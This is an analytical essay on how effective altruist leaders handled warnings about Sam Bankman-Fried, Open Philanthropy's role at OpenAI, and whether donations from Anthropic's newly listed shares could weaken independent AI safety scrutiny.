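In 2013 Bankman-Fried, then a student, met Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give money away. In autumn 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre, started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research. They planned to donate half its profits. Effective altruists supplied the initial funding and nearly all the early staff.

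TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes how Alameda split within months. In April 2018 four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, which included the line "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, and the four left along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

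According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others complained to MacAskill, to the philosopher Nick Beckstead and to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. The sources say the leaders played down the concerns or treated them as an ordinary quarrel in a young company. The Centre's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 but took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019, the year he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

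In 2022 Beckstead led the new FTX Future Fund, which gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, who was an unpaid adviser to the fund. FTX collapsed that November, losing more than $8 billion of its customers' money, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The leaders had assumed that the movement could safely promote Bankman-Fried as a donor. By 2022, dropping that assumption would have meant losing the fund. But this doesn't explain their response in 2018, when nobody knew he would become a billionaire. They still had something to lose then, though less than in 2022. *We need an independent investigation* (2024), a critical review of the public record, reports that he had already given the careers organisation 80,000 Hours at least a tenth of everything it raised in its first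 six years. An early Alameda employee also told TIME that his standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out if they hoped to work for its organisations.

### Why FTX's success seemed to answer the warnings

MacAskill (2024) explains his thinking differently in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return. The people who had left Alameda expected it to fail. When Alameda and FTX became enormously successful, he thought that those people had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of these former critics seemed to agree, since they advised the Future Fund, took its grants or traded on FTX. One wrote after the collapse that they had "conceded epistemic defeat".

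The profits were good evidence against the prediction that Alameda would fail, but little evidence that Bankman-Fried was honest, because someone who lies to investors can also get rich. One reader replied to MacAskill that people who stayed close to FTX also kept their access to its money, so their behaviour did not prove that their doubts had gone.

Some people did still have doubts. Another reader had estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% chance each year of losing customers' funds to hacking or bad investments, rather than fraud. The reader had also recommended leaving FTX's name off the Future Fund. They thought several people had each known part of the story but hadn't combined what they knew, much as in a hidden profile. One person the reader warned later forgot most of the warning.

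The *New Yorker* reported that in July 2022 someone told a private online group of the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. A member of the group recalled that most replies only expressed thanks. MacAskill says he does not remember seeing the message.

The accounts also conflict over what MacAskill heard in 2018. TIME's sources say that people warned him about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty and relationships with subordinates, while he has described complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran the business. Both sides have interests to protect. TIME's main named source is a close friend of Mac Aulay, who lost her place at the company, while MacAskill has his reputation and possible lawsuits to consider. *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, by another employee who left in 2018, gives a milder picture. Bankman-Fried let the author advise job applicants not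 to join Alameda, and the author's severance agreement did not forbid criticism. But the author agrees that the accounting was bad.

### What the investigations covered

Effective Ventures, two charities that housed the Centre, 80,000 Hours and other projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, said his team had interviewed dozens of people and read tens of thousands of documents. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's associates had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

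This finding is credible, but it concerns knowledge of a crime and does not address who had heard about the earlier dishonesty or why they went on promoting him. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from its board, called for an outside investigation with public results. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs and were then "uninterested in reforms or investigations".

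The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, reported in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that two trustees of the British charity had roles in FTX's philanthropy, and that it was sometimes unclear who they were acting for. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The regulator found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests. Both resigned during the inquiry.

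People in the movement still disagree about whether a wider investigation would be useful. In the discussion under Kagan's *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024), one participant argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so studying how well they worked would teach little. Others replied that firsthand reports of dishonesty from former colleagues were more than rumours.

Defenders of the leaders also point out that professional investors missed the fraud, but investors had less reason to look for it. An investment with a 25% chance of losing everything to fraud and a 75% chance of tripling is still worth 2.25 times its price on average. A charity that accepts stolen money has no such upside, and may have to return the money and explain itself to the public.

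Routine checks on large donors would have been cheap by comparison. One commenter doubted that any group outside FTX would have taken responsibility for even a $60,000 investigation, which is less than 0.04% of what the Future Fund gave away. Effective Ventures tightened its checks on donors and began separating its projects into independent organisations only after FTX had collapsed.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

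In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It assumed that a few leading AI developers would be essential to reducing the risks from AI, and that close involvement with one of them was among the best ways to help. It hoped to make safety research more respectable, improve safety researchers' career prospects, and be ready if powerful AI arrived within 20 years.

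Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had initially disagreed about whether distributing AI widely would make it safer. By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it expected some in future. It also listed questions for later reviews, including whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Few organisations in the earlier cases had planned to test their assumptions so directly.

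At the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations. The announcement does not record what the two men said about the grant to OpenAI, and the foundation had also consulted other organisations. It is therefore an inference that these relationships influenced the grant, though a reasonable one to investigate.

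Critics argue that the grant may have helped to speed up a dangerous race. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have got started without the grant. The commenter thought OpenAI would probably have raised other money or created its for-profit company sooner. Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the commenter admitted that it is hard to establish what difference a board member makes.

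Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A $30 million grant then pays for 30 experiments, which have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of producing at least one. But if other donors would have given the same sum, the grant paid for no additional experiments. The disagreement is mostly about what those donors would have done, which nobody can now observe.

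The endorsement may also have mattered more than the money. Some effective altruists believe the partnership encouraged talented people who were worried about AI to work at OpenAI, where they could make its research safer, faster or both. Karnofsky has defended the grant, arguing in part that it gave his foundation a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A vote on the board turned out to give much less power than it had seemed to in 2017. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat.

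Dario Amodei had given up on OpenAI much earlier. He and six colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and partly because of personal conflicts. The founders still held the belief behind the 2017 grant, that people worried about AI should work where the most advanced systems are built. Christiano has since joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity attached to the company.

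### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders assumed that a careful company among the leading developers would make AI development safer. In 2022 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the most advanced ones to study their dangers, but that it should not race ahead or encourage excitement about giant models. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which competitors will have to raise their own standards if Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed. In an October 2026 statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that this strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier.

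Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gives more specific reasons in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. A leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others might adopt, test policies that regulators could later require, and collect data on what advanced AI can do.

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. An outsider could advise on that work but would have far less control over the result. Carlsmith took the danger of AI seriously when he joined, having spent years writing about how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. He showed his essay about the move to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

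Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, complains in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that some people in the field still assume certain companies are "good guys". In his view, all the companies are in the same race to the bottom. Other critics fear that companies employ safety researchers partly to look responsible while developing AI as fast as before.

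It is hard to think of a result that would settle this dispute, because nobody can compare the world with one in which Anthropic does not exist, and the company could succeed commercially whichever side is right. Its supporters can credit the race to the top when competitors copy one of its safeguards, and if competitors release models faster, its critics can say that Anthropic has added to the pressure.

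### A revised policy and a resignation

Anthropic had a procedure that might have forced it to act against its strategy. Many people understood its safety policy as a commitment to pause development if the company could not keep the risks low enough. A new version in early 2026 dropped the commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it held back alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. That could be true, but the same argument applies to almost any precaution that takes time. The change also left outsiders without a clear point at which they could say the company had promised to stop.

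In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of nine criticisms. He also cited $500 billion in deals for computing power, a leaked draft law that would have overridden parts of state AI laws, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said in 2022.

Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the policy had to be more flexible. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft law and the comment better. He also listed decisions that cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic money, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. He adds that Anthropic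 could be the best company available and still be inadequate. The sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but they could still speed up a race despite their sincerity.

On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he objected to unsafe development practices and thought people were underestimating AI's capabilities. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and that 100 million people saw his posts.

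Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Because his objection cost him those options, it is more convincing than criticism from a competitor, though this does not show that he was right about the risk.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is evidence against simple pressure to agree, because a senior employee felt able to endorse a damaging criticism in public. But his agreement did not require the company to change course. British officials had likewise agreed with Mark Walport about preventing emergencies and left their plans largely unchanged.

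### The public break

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. The same day trading began, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI.

Nolan reports that some prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic in the months before the listing. One critic, Steven Adler, said that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler is a former researcher at OpenAI, a competitor, and co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies. The researchers he knows are also not a representative sample. Anthropic replied that it was still putting safety first and still trying to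 make companies compete on safety.

These critics of Anthropic spoke out before any disaster, whereas effective altruists waited until FTX collapsed to reconsider their support for Bankman-Fried. The company's growth and revised policy seem to have turned some of them against it, while others had never accepted its strategy. A researcher who breaks openly with Anthropic may still lose a job or unvested shares, and a safety group may lose access to models it needs to test. Future donations from Anthropic's founders and staff may soon matter to many groups as well.

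### From company shares to safety grants

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from AI safety and effective altruism, and they received shares in the company. The listing will let them sell shares to the public and give away the proceeds. Some of the money may go through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or other grantmakers, who will choose which safety groups to support. Some of those groups examine Anthropic's models or propose laws that would restrict the company.

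| Link in the chain | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Anthropic | $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, then a fall towards $1 trillion by 28 November | Market price |
| Anthropic's pledge to charity | 5% of its shares, worth $88 billion at the first price and $50 billion at the second | Pledged |
| The seven founders' pledges | 80% of their equity | Pledged |
| New American philanthropy from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | Projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing |
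| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Made before Anthropic listed |

The pledges come from KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and the market values come from Nolan. The last two figures come from Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and has an interest in encouraging new donors, made the $40 billion projection. His projection covers every kind of charity, and it is not clear how much will go to AI safety.

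The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If that sum stayed the same and Anthropic's shareholders gave $1.2 billion a year, which is 3% of Berger's $40 billion, they would provide 40% of the combined total.

OpenAI's wealth reaches the field more directly, through the OpenAI Foundation. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). These directors can therefore oversee the company and also decide how much money its critics receive.

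### Would this money weaken scrutiny?

Some effective altruists think donations from Anthropic's staff would skew AI safety work, even if every donor acted in good faith. Anthropic's staff are likely to believe in its strategy, since people who think it reckless seldom join and may leave. They will tend to give to groups whose tests feed into the company's safety policy, or whose research improves its models. Groups that want Anthropic to stop will grow more slowly. Funding would then shape what the field believes without anyone asking a researcher to soften a finding, much as Firestone's ties to carmakers limited what it learned about drivers.

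Stan adds that the budgets of independent investigators will come to depend on the value of the companies they investigate. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price would reduce the value of its 5% pledge by $500 million. A group that found a serious fault in Claude could therefore reduce the money available to its own field.

Supporters of the new money can reply that any community funds work it believes in, and that thousands of employees will not all have the same opinions. Some may pay for criticism of their own employer. The critics answer that donors need only agree enough to affect which groups grow. In early 2026 they proposed ways to check their argument within five years:

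- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on the development of advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of model evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or outside the AI industry.

They would consider themselves wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

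These predictions are useful, but they mostly concern who receives money. The first could come true even if every recipient remained critical. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits could mean that donors were protecting Anthropic, or that they thought other work was more effective. Researchers could test the effect on scrutiny more directly by comparing how evaluators with and without such funding judge the same model.

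METR's recent conduct is evidence against the argument. METR relies on AI companies for access to unreleased models and internal data. Mowshowitz noted in October 2026 that METR had questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. In November, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI had accelerated the company's research. An organisation afraid to offend Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about this.

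Even so, METR criticised a report but did not tell Anthropic to stop developing a model, and the criticism came before donations from the newly listed shares could have had much effect. Redwood Research's part in investigating OpenAI's agents is similar evidence, though OpenAI had invited the investigators.

The public record shows close ties, large pledges and an overlap between the people who govern OpenAI and those who govern its charity. The critics infer that the money will change what safety groups are willing to find, but they give no example of a group that has already softened a result. Many of them also have a stake. PauseAI would gain support if donors lost faith in Anthropic, and people who left the company want to show that they were right to leave. Those who reject the charge often work for Anthropic or expect to distribute its employees' donations. The first clear test may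 come when a group that depends on such donations concludes that Anthropic should not release a model, and its donors have to decide whether to renew its funding.
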